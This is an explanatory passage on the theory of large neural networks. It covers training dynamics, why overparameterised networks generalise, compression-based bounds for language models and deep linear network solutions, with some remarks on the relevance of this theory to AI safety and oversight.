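# Theoretical understanding of large neural networks: the open questions, their bearing on AI safety, and the case for university research

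## What it means to understand a large neural network

In deep learning, engineers make software by writing down a flexible mathematical function, called a neural network, and a procedure that fits it to examples. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and most other prominent AI systems run on very large neural networks. Engineers know how to build and train these networks, but they lack a theory that explains why the networks cope with new inputs, predicts what a particular training run will produce, or guarantees how the finished system will behave. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have worked towards such a theory since the mid-20th century, and the need for it has become more pressing as companies give AI systems more work with less supervision.

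### Networks, loss and training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. Its output goes on to the next layer. In Penn State's *Can Mathematics Reveal the Depth of Deep Learning?* (2026), the mathematician Leonid Berlyand gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. It takes in a list of pixel brightnesses and outputs a choice from 0 to 9, and the layers in between pick out increasingly complex features of the image. The weights are the network's parameters, and nobody sets them by hand.

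Training sets them. It starts from random values and from a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the training data. Write θ for the list of all parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope, then does the same again, many thousands of times:

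θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The factor η is the learning rate, one of the hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before training. A bad choice can ruin a run. If the loss is a parabola with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, so with a learning rate above 2/c, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the one before. In practice, engineers compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step and use refinements of the rule, but the principle is the same.

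A language model's data are text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from the Swiss institutes ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The original Apertus vocabulary had 131,072 tokens, so a network that spread its probability evenly would have a loss of ln 131,072, or about 11.8, and training lowers the loss from there.

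The first Apertus models had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then shapes the base model into an assistant. For Apertus 1.5, the team first fine-tuned the models on example answers. They then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks the model's answers (to mathematics problems, for instance) and the updates make successful answers more probable. Finally, they trained the models on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better answer in each pair. Commercial developers follow roughly the same order at much greater expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system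 from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Complete records, little foresight

The people who train a network can record every weight, gradient and loss value, then change one thing and run the training again. Xu and colleagues released their weights, code, data pipelines and intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of the network partway through training, so outsiders can retrace much of the work too. Most leading developers disclose far less, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an obstacle to independent research. Disclosure would not be enough to understand these networks, though, because developers with full access to their own models are still surprised by them.

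OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. No failing test or odd training curve pointed to a cause. OpenAI eventually found one in the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, where a reward signal meant to mark good answers favoured creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training had spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI had designed both the reward and the training, and could diagnose the habit once it investigated, but it had no method for predicting the habit from the design.

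Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the central challenge is "not opacity, but complexity". The update rule fits on one line, but it ties billions of parameters to one another nonlinearly. The course of training also depends on the hyperparameters in subtle ways, and no one has yet found a simple mathematical description of the training data, though anyone with access can read them. Daniel Kunin contrasted machine learning with civil engineering in an interview published alongside the paper by Imbue, an AI company that funds some of this research. A bridge designer designs the bridge itself and can work out how a design choice affects whether it falls, while a machine-learning engineer designs a process that then makes the product.

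Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights that nobody can interpret. They argue that understanding, at least for humans so far, requires a compact description, and that some skills may have none. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Go has no such list, because any small set of rules leaves out a great deal of information about how to play better. Recognising everyday objects looks more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns, but no principle implies these facts, so both people and networks have to learn them from the world.

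The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Lillicrap and Kording report that attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, had mostly stalled at about 100,000 free parameters. Failing to find a short description does not prove that none exists, and they acknowledge that one may be found.

*On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) takes a less demanding standard from the physicist Richard Feynman, that we understand a theory if we can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. An engineer who cannot calculate the path of a turbulent fluid can still work out whether the flow will be turbulent from the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. Similarly, we understand something about a network if we can make a true statement about how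 it will train or behave without simulating it in detail. This kind of understanding comes in degrees, and we can have some of it without an account of every weight. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is compatible with this standard, since they doubted that trained networks could be described briefly but thought that architectures, loss functions and learning rules could be studied.

### Explanation, prediction and guarantee

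People who ask for a theory of deep learning may want to know why training works, what will happen if they change something, or what cannot happen. Progress on one of these questions often brings little progress on the others.

Explanation has gone furthest in simplified networks. A deep linear network is a network without the nonlinear functions, so that its output is just a product of weight matrices applied to the input. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the training of such networks in 2014, for a convenient kind of data and starting point. The relation between inputs and correct outputs then splits into independent patterns, each with a strength s. In a two-layer network, and in suitable units of time, the network's grasp a of a pattern obeys

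da/dt = 2a(s − a)

When a starts small, it barely changes at first, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Stronger patterns rise sooner. If a starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at about t = 1.0, and a pattern of strength 1 at about t = 3.5. Researchers see similar behavior in ordinary nonlinear networks, which often learn simpler functions before more complex ones and sometimes improve in sudden steps. The derivation doesn't hold for those networks, so the equation explains their behavior only by analogy, though the analogy is a good one.

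The best-known prediction concerns the learning rate. A learning rate that suits a narrow network, with few neurons per layer, usually fails in a wide one, and trying out values on a very large model costs too much. Greg Yang and collaborators worked out how the updates should scale with width for a network to keep learning useful features as it grows. Their scheme, the maximal update parameterisation or μP, writes the learning rate as

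η = η₀ · widthᶜ

where theory supplies the exponent c and the engineer tunes only η₀. The prediction is that the best η₀ will stay nearly the same at every sufficiently large width. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, with transformers (the architecture behind most language models) of several widths, the best learning rate fell as width grew under the standard scheme and hardly moved under μP. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and carry the setting over to a large one. Jamie Simon, in the Imbue interview, compared this to testing a scale model of a bridge, which helps only if the builder knows how stresses change with size. The mathematics strictly covers the limit of infinite width, and it does not fully account for how well the method works at the widths engineers use.

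A guarantee rules something out. Classical optimisation theory has a clean one for losses that are convex, or bowl-shaped, as in linear regression. Suppose the curvature nowhere exceeds β and the learning rate η is at most 1/β. Then after T steps of gradient descent the loss cannot exceed its lowest possible value by more than

‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / (2ηT)

where θ₀ is the starting point and θ* a best setting of the parameters. Doubling the number of steps halves the worst case, whatever the data, and no experiment is necessary. But the loss of a neural network is not convex, so the theorem does not apply to it, and even where it does apply it covers only the training loss and not performance on new inputs.

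Most guarantees in the field hold under their assumptions, but the systems of interest do not meet those assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, labels each result as a theorem, a proof sketch, an empirical law or an open research programme, so that readers can see where the assumptions stop applying. A theorem may show that training converges in very wide networks whose internal features hardly change, without explaining how other networks learn features. A proof of robustness may cover deliberate attacks of a specified kind but not ordinary drift in the inputs.

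### Physics, biology and psychology

The same network can also be studied at different levels of detail, which Simon and colleagues compare to physics, biology and psychology. Psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals, which researchers study by watching what it does. Biology corresponds to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the internal parts and steps by which a trained network produces its outputs. Physics would be a mathematical account of training in terms of coarse quantities such as the loss or the average change in a layer's weights. Simon and colleagues note a rough parallel with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs it.

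Researchers at each level would study the goblins differently. A psychologist of models would count creature metaphors and note which personality settings bring them out. An interpretability researcher would look for the internal features that become active just before the word "goblin" and test whether suppressing them removes the habit. A physicist of models would ask why a reward applied in one mode changed behaviour in the others, and how large the change should have been given the data and the learning rate. No present theory can answer this last question, though an answer would come closest to a forecast.

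None of these levels replaces the others. In the interview, Simon said that explaining cognition from quantum physics alone would be very difficult, but that explaining why neurons fire is impossible without atomic physics. The biology is still unsettled. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", with a growing number of intriguing results but little agreement on a framework.

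The comparison with physics has a known weakness. A few variables such as temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are alike and interchangeable, and their past states soon stop affecting them. Lillicrap and Kording object that brain cells have none of these properties, and the weights of a trained network seem to lack them too. This is a stronger objection to hopes for a short description of what a trained network computes than to a theory of totals and averages, which can follow laws even when individual weights do not. For example, the loss of large networks falls along smooth curves as the networks grow, although no one can yet derive these curves from first principles.

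### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues' paper of April 2026 is the fullest recent statement of what such a physics should be. The fourteen researchers work at Berkeley, Harvard, New York University, Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania, the Flatiron Institute and the Astera Institute. Most had recently finished their doctorates, and the paper grew out of a week-long retreat. They call the theory learning mechanics and offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging. Some simplified networks, such as the linear ones above, have exact solutions. Letting width or depth go to infinity makes the mathematics tractable and still gives insight into real networks. Simple empirical laws describe large-scale quantities, especially the loss. Researchers can separate the effects of individual hyperparameters, as μP does for width. And networks with different architectures and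 data often develop similar internal representations, which suggests a common cause.

The paper also lists ten open directions, which its authors expect the theory to settle within a decade:

1. Find solvable models of learning that are both deep and nonlinear.
2. Build a theory of the structure in natural data.
3. Establish whether training implicitly favours functions of low complexity, and on what measure.
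4. Define mathematically the features that networks learn.
5. Determine whether finite networks are best seen as approximations to infinite ones.
6. Understand the hyperparameters and, where possible, eliminate them.
7. Predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance.
8. Relate the curvature of the loss to architecture, features and generalisation.
9. Explain what makes a good optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates.
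10. Say in what sense models that trained differently learn similar representations.

Simon and colleagues give three reasons for wanting the theory. The first is scientific, since principles of learning in artificial networks may help explain brains, much as the steam engine led to thermodynamics. The second is practical, since the theory could replace trial and error in designing and training models. The third is safety. They argue that regulators find it hard to govern a technology nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory that identified the right variables might help them and give interpretability a firmer basis. They also ask that the theory be "humble", with explicit limits and no attempt to describe everything. *Quick paper review*, a critical reading on the forum LessWrong, points out a limit that matters a good deal for oversight, which is that learning mechanics does not aim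 to recover the algorithms inside any particular network or to provide a rigorous tool for auditing one.

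## Why networks that could memorise their data still generalise

Training lowers a network's loss on the training data, but its users need it to work on new examples. The generalisation gap is the average loss on fresh examples from the same source as the training data, minus the average loss on the training data. A network that stored every training example and learned nothing else would have no training loss and a very large gap. Large networks have more than enough capacity to do this, yet they usually do far better on new examples than memorisation would allow. The mathematics that explains small gaps in simpler models does not obviously apply to them.

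Engineers can measure the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data without a theory of generalisation. If they test a trained network on 10,000 examples held out of training, its true error rate will exceed the measured one by at most about 1.5 percentage points, with 99% confidence, whatever the network's internal structure. A theory of generalisation is harder to produce, because it must identify a property of the network and its training that explains why the gap had to be small.

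### A bound from description length

One such property is a short description. Suppose someone fixes a code for writing models down before seeing any data, and the trained model takes C bits in that code. Suppose also that the n training examples are independent and that the loss on each lies between 0 and 1, as an error rate does. For a single model chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap above ε to e^(−2nε²). But training chooses the model after looking at the data, so a bound has to cover every model it might have chosen. C bits can distinguish at most 2^C models, and the chance that any of them has a gap above ε is therefore at most 2^C · e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

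gap ≤ √( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

With a million training examples and δ = 0.01, a network with a billion 16-bit weights has C = 16 billion and a bound of about 74. Theorists call this bound vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A model that compresses to 10,000 bits gets a bound of about 0.06. The bound drops below 1 only when the description is shorter than roughly 2.9 bits per training example. The formula does not include the number of weights, so a billion-weight network that compressed to 10,000 bits would also get a bound of about 0.06. The formula assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, and its guarantee does not apply otherwise.

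### Networks that fit random labels

Many theorists once expected that the architecture of a network, or the penalties that engineers add to discourage complicated solutions (known as regularisation), stopped it from memorising. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, undermined that expectation with a simple experiment. They took standard image-recognition networks, replaced the label of every training image with a random one, and trained as before. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so guessing gets 10% right. Without regularisation the results were:

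| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 × 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels slowed training only slightly and required no change to the learning rate. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fit 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. The networks could even fit images of pure noise. When only some labels were wrong, test error rose steadily with their share, so the networks were learning the remaining pattern while memorising the wrong labels. Regularisation raised test accuracy by a few percentage points (the small Inception reached 89.05% with it), but the networks still generalised without it, and it usually did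 not stop them from memorising.

The two runs differ only in their labels, so any explanation of why their gaps differ has to depend on the labels. The standard measures of the time do not. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class fits random labels on average, and for these networks it is close to its maximum of 1, so the bound it gives is vacuous. Uniform stability measures how much one training example can alter the result, and it is a property of the algorithm alone. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points with d coordinates each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, a small fraction of the number these networks had.

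### A limit on uniform convergence

An obvious fix is to count only the models that gradient descent would reach. Dozens of bounds took this approach, for instance by measuring how far the weights move from their starting values. Nearly all relied on uniform convergence, which requires the training loss to be close to the true loss for every model in some class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a problem with uniform convergence that better measurements of the weights would not fix.

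They first trained five-layer networks on different amounts of data from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Test error fell as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, but two prominent bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With sixteen times as much data, the error drops by about 70% while the bounds rise more than sixfold. These results are for training on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

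"Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning" proves that uniform-convergence bounds can be unavoidably loose. Its example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few coordinates that determine the class and a very large number that are random noise. Gradient descent produces weights with a correct part and a noise part, which is a sum of the noise in the training examples. The noise part is almost unrelated to the noise in a new input, so it barely affects the answer and test error is tiny. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a dataset that is exactly as probable, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform-convergence bound on the gap between training and test error must hold for nearly all probable datasets and all reachable models together, so it must cover this classifier on the reversed dataset. The bound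 therefore cannot be smaller than 1 − ε, even though every reachable model has a test error below ε.

They produced the same effect in an ordinary network with 100,000 hidden neurons, which learned to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network misclassified every point in a dataset made by moving each training point onto the other sphere and swapping its label, even though its error on random test points was low and still falling. These are constructed examples, and the researchers acknowledge that adding regularisation might allow uniform convergence to explain generalisation. They conjecture that training real networks finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities in places where new inputs almost never fall.

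### Double descent

According to the textbooks, test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow, because models that are too small miss the pattern and models that are too large fit the noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and collaborators drew wide attention to a second part of the curve, where test error often falls again as the model grows beyond the size needed to fit the training data perfectly. They called this double descent, though *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points out that Manfred Opper and colleagues had described it by 1989.

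Even a polynomial can fit noisy data exactly and still generalise. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) fit noisy samples of a smooth curve with the first p members of a standard family of polynomials. Test error peaks when p equals the number of samples n, because only one combination then passes through all the samples, and it swings wildly between them. Beyond the peak, infinitely many combinations fit, and gradient descent starting from zero reaches the one with the smallest coefficients. In this family, high-degree terms need larger coefficients to make the same contribution, so the fit uses low degrees for the overall shape and high degrees only for small corrections that reach the noisy points. Fitting the noise therefore does little harm, which researchers call benign overfitting.

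Neural networks show similar curves under some conditions. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) describes convolutional networks trained for up to 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. In networks wide enough to fit all the training data, test error fell, rose and fell again during training. Test error also rises when the model's size stays fixed and the dataset grows towards the critical ratio. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows this in a model as simple as linear regression.

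Double descent may matter little for today's systems. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) supports the second point with measurements of effective parameters, which reflect how complex a network's predictions are on unseen examples. By this measure, bigger networks are not necessarily more complex, which removes the apparent conflict with the U-shaped curve. On this reading, double descent is mostly a result of plotting error against the wrong quantity. Lavie and colleagues still draw a practical lesson from it. The modeller has to choose p carefully below the peak, but far above it almost any p works, which is useful when a model is so expensive that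 a company will train it only once.

### Which of the many solutions

If a network has enough weights to fit its data in countless ways, how well it generalises depends on which solution training reaches. The tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others is called implicit bias. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, which requires 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. Every point on a line satisfies this equation. Gradient descent from zero moves only in the direction (2, 1), so it stops at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1. This is the solution with the smallest sum of squares, even though the loss has no term penalising large weights. The scale of the inputs also affects the solution, and here the weight on the larger input grew twice as much as the other.

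In deep networks it is less clear where the bias comes from. Wilson cites two experiments as evidence against the common view that it comes from the randomness of training on small batches. In one, large image networks trained on the full dataset at every step did nearly as well as networks trained on random batches. In the other, researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting with low loss, and these networks also generalised competitively. Random guessing is feasible only for small networks, but the result suggests that, among the settings that fit the data, those that generalise take up much more of the space of possible weights than those that do not. An optimiser would then be unlikely to reach a bad setting unless something steered it there. The dynamics of training may strengthen a bias that the architecture already has.

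Theorists have tried to make "simple" precise mainly through compression. The bound above treats all C-bit models alike, but the same argument works if one assigns each model h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data and replaces C ln 2 with ln(1/P(h)). PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a distribution Q over models around the trained one. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures how far Q departs from the prior. If many nearby settings of the weights would do equally well, it takes fewer bits to specify one of them. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method to get meaningful bounds for networks trained on real digit labels and vacuous ones for random labels, a distinction the older measures missed. By 2022 researchers could guarantee, at 95% confidence, that a CIFAR-10 model with millions of weights had at most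 16.6% error, although getting bounds this tight meant heavily altering the training procedure.

A related idea is the flat minimum, where the weights can change a good deal without raising the loss much, so one can round them coarsely and store them in fewer bits. Flatness is popular because curvature is easy to measure, but curvature depends on which weights one uses to represent a function. If one multiplies the weights going into a neuron by 10 and divides the weights coming out by 10, a network with the usual ReLU nonlinearity still computes exactly the same function, but the curvature of a squared loss with respect to each outgoing weight rises a hundredfold. Flatness can therefore help explain generalisation when it makes a network compressible, but it cannot by itself measure simplicity.

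### Guarantees for language models

The formula gives a more promising figure for language models, but their training doesn't meet its assumptions. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the tokens were independent examples, the formula would limit the gap in error rate to about 0.16, at 16 bits per parameter and with no compression. However, each token depends on the ones before it. The usual loss, −log p, is also unbounded, because the model may give the correct token a probability close to zero.

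Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoided the first problem by treating whole documents as the examples. To address the second, they mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, which limits how large the loss can be. But a training set has far fewer documents than tokens, so they had to compress the models so heavily that the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

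A year later, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derived a bound that counts individual tokens as data points. It compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the preceding text. This difference averages zero whatever the preceding text was. A running sum of such differences is called a martingale, and it concentrates around zero at much the same rate as a sum of independent terms, so a bound of the familiar form holds with n equal to the number of tokens. The much larger n allows milder compression. Storing each weight of Meta's LLaMA2 models in 2 bits was enough, and the compressed models still write good text.

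On a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bounds for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 were 4.28 bits of loss per token and a 47.5% chance that its first guess at the next token would be wrong. Random guessing scores 14.97 bits and 99.99%. The 70-billion-parameter model predicts text better, but its bounds were worse, at 6.39 bits and 58.3%. Its description is ten times as long, which raises the formula's allowance for the gap in error rate from about 0.06 to about 0.20 and more than cancels its advantage in prediction.

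The compressed models still capture more than crude word statistics. A Markov chain is a table of how often each token follows the one or few before it. On a web-text dataset, the best bound for a Markov chain was 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for a compressed GPT-2. In a separate test, heavier compression made small GPT-2 models lose the ability to reproduce random sequences much faster than sequences generated by a rule, as one would expect if patterns take fewer bits to store than isolated facts.

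Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, took up the question of size. They consider models with one parameter for every 20 training tokens, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a fixed computing budget. Let 𝒞 be the bits of description per token, times ln 2. Older bounds had a leading term proportional to √𝒞, and theirs is proportional to 𝒞, which is smaller when 𝒞 is below 1. This is possible because their inequality takes account of how much the loss actually varies from token to token. With 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, 𝒞 is about 1/9, and the bound on the gap adds up as follows, in the natural-logarithm units of the previous section:

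- about 1.2 from description length, 𝒞 ln 50,000
- about 0.03 from the variation in the loss
- about 0.47 from mixing in uniform guesses
- about 0.1 from rounding the weights

The total is about 1.8. Adding it to the training loss of about 2 gives a bound of about 3.8, which is meaningful because a bound becomes vacuous only near 11. The bound is still very loose, because the true gap between training and test loss is tiny when a model sees each piece of text about once.

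The title's "generalize better with scale" needs qualification, because at a fixed number of bits per parameter the bound's two largest terms do not shrink as models grow. They shrink only if information per token falls. Finzi and colleagues estimate this information from the training curve by adding up how far the loss at each moment exceeded its final value. In the Pythia models, an open family of up to 12 billion parameters, the total grew roughly as the square root of the amount of data, so each token added less and less. At these sizes the method gives worse bounds than counting bits, and the fitted curves for the two methods cross only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. The method also takes the shape of the training curve as given and, as Finzi and colleagues concede, does not explain why the complexity is low.

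Both sets of token-level bounds cover only the next token after passages from the training data, if that token were drawn afresh. They leave out much of what users care about, including performance on new passages, the long texts that a model produces from its own earlier words, and whether an answer is true or harmful. Lotfi and colleagues found that an estimate of the quantity they bound correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks across several sizes of GPT-2. This is some reassurance, but the sample is small and comes from a single family of models. The same researchers also found looser bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2 than for the base models, because post-training pulls a model away from predicting ordinary text. The looser bounds are not evidence about how reliably the chat models do their own job.

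### Wilson's case against the mystery

Wilson, a co-author of these language-model bounds, argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He reproduces the behaviour that seemed strange in neural networks using models that are already well understood. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, finds a simple fit to simple data but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical method, fits CIFAR-10 with partly random labels and loses accuracy gradually as more labels are randomised, much as Zhang and colleagues' networks did. Wilson recommends allowing every solution but preferring simple ones, and notes that bounds based on compression have for decades given better guarantees for models built this way.

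The main reply comes from Zhang and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that no one had found a precise formal measure by which these enormous models are simple, and who kept to this position in 2021. Wilson answers that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the model, is such a measure. But no algorithm can compute it in general, so in practice researchers use the size of a compressed file, which depends on the compression method. The bounds for LLaMA2 show how much this can matter, because the better model has the larger file and gets the worse guarantee. Parameter count, size of weights, flatness, effective parameters and file size can each rank the simplicity of two networks differently, and the field has no accepted way to decide which ranking is right.

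Nagarajan and Kolter extended their theorem to PAC-Bayes bounds, so it also bears on Wilson's claim. The two positions are compatible if real networks still work after compression and the constructed ones do not. Nagarajan and Kolter suggested that bounds on compressed networks succeed because compression removes the tiny irregularities. The guarantee then applies only to the compressed network. This matters little when people use the compressed version, as they often do with open language models, but it leaves the original's behaviour unexplained.

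Wilson seems right that generalisation in large networks does not contradict statistics, and that much of the surprise came from using measures that do not account for which solution training reaches. He does not explain, or claim to explain, why training on real data leads to compressible solutions, and he calls it an open question why larger models should have a stronger bias towards them. A compression bound can certify that a trained network generalises, but an engineer cannot use it to predict which architecture or dataset will produce such a network. Partly for this reason, Simon and colleagues want the field to prioritise accurate predictions of typical behaviour over worst-case bounds.

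### Two proposals from 2026

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) attempts to explain generalisation by following the path training takes. It stacks the network's outputs on all training examples into one long vector, then separates the directions in which training reduced the loss, called the signal channel, from those in which training did nothing, called the reservoir. Errors in the reservoir cannot affect predictions on new inputs because they never moved the weights. Within the signal channel, a real pattern pushes the weights the same way in batch after batch, so its effect grows in proportion to training time, while the random differences between batches accumulate only as the square root of time.

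For squared loss, they also prove that the change in a network's predictions on new inputs is a fixed linear function of the change in its training outputs, even when its internal features shift a great deal. In a small test, the changes this relation predicted had a correlation of 0.991 with the true changes and a relative error of 16.5%. Their theory also leads to a practical rule that updates a weight only when its average gradient over a batch is large compared with the variation between examples. They report that this reduces memorisation in several small problems.

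The mathematics is neat, but it explains less than the title suggests. The linear function depends on the whole course of training, so it can be computed only after the network has been trained. The reservoir also gives no exact answer to the random-label puzzle, because a network that fits every noisy label has no training error left in any direction, and so none of the noise can be in the reservoir. The explanation must then rely on directions that training used only slightly, and on the argument about batches, whose assumptions are harder to check in a large model.

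*Neural Expansion* (2026), from a group mostly at Florida State University, looks at the inputs instead. It measures how far one can move from a training example in a given direction before the network changes its answer, and argues that new examples get the right label because they fall within that distance. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the average distance grew from about 7 to 11.5 between the first and the fiftieth pass through the data, and over ten passes its growth had a correlation of 0.99 with test accuracy. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost anything that increases steadily during training will correlate with accuracy over a single run. A better test would compare networks that all fit their training data but generalise differently, and check whether these distances predict which ones generalise well.

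## How training picks one solution among many

To predict which of the many possible solutions a training run will reach, theorists have to track how the weights change during training. They can do this exactly only in very simple networks, though they can calculate a few coarse features of the path in realistic ones. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that runs with identical architectures can end in different kinds of solution, some of which memorise while others generalise, and argues that better predictions might let developers intervene before a run reaches a harmful one.

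### Strong patterns first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, reduced the two-layer linear network to two numbers per pattern. Let a be the weight that carries a pattern of strength s from the input to the hidden layer, and b the weight that carries it on to the output. The loss for that pattern is ½(s − ab)², and gradient descent with very small steps gives, in suitable units of time,

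da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight moves at a rate proportional to the other, so neither moves much while both are tiny. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product u = ab, which measures the network's grasp of the pattern, obeys the equation from the opening section, du/dt = 2u(s − u). Its solution from a starting value u₀ is

u(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

The network has half learned the pattern when u = s/2, which happens at time ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s). With u₀ = 0.001, this formula gives the earlier figures of about 1.0 for a pattern of strength 4 and 3.5 for one of strength 1. When the network has half learned the stronger pattern, it has learned less than 1% of the weaker one.

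A linear network with a single layer can compute exactly the same functions, but it learns them differently. The learned strength u of each pattern follows du/dt = s − u, where s is the pattern's strength in the data. If u starts near zero, it reaches half of s at about t = 0.7 for every pattern, strong or weak, so the stages must come from depth. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates the stages with a dataset about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A deep linear network learns the division between animals and plants first because it accounts for more of the data than the division between bird and fish or between tree and flower. Children also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones.

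The order of learning affects the final solution if training stops early. It also matters if the hidden layer is too narrow to hold every pattern, because the network then keeps only the strongest ones. Simon and colleagues list several things that strengthen the preference, including smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights.

A preference for the easiest pattern can also do harm. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks used only the simplest feature when trained on data in which several features, some simple and some complex, each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others made no difference. Such a network would fail on inputs where the simple feature no longer matched the label.

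The exact solution requires inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, and starting weights that are small and already lined up with the patterns. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, the formula closely matched linear networks that started from small random weights, and reasonably approximated a nonlinear network on the same task. They warned that this agreement probably depended on the task. The formula is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody has a list of the patterns in text and their strengths. A linear network's patterns come from correlations between inputs and outputs, but much of what a language model learns, such as how to follow an argument, is not a correlation of that kind.

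### Lazy and rich training

When many solutions fit the data exactly, the size of the starting weights can decide between them. The previous section's example had two coefficients and one training example, which required 2w₁ + w₂ = 5, and gradient descent from zero reached (2, 1). Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a slightly deeper version in which each coefficient is a difference of two squares, p² − q², and training adjusts p and q. The model can still compute any linear function. If every p and q starts at the same value α, all the coefficients start at zero, whatever α is, but their theorem shows that the final coefficients depend on α. For this example it gives:

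| Starting value α | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Test error if only the first input matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
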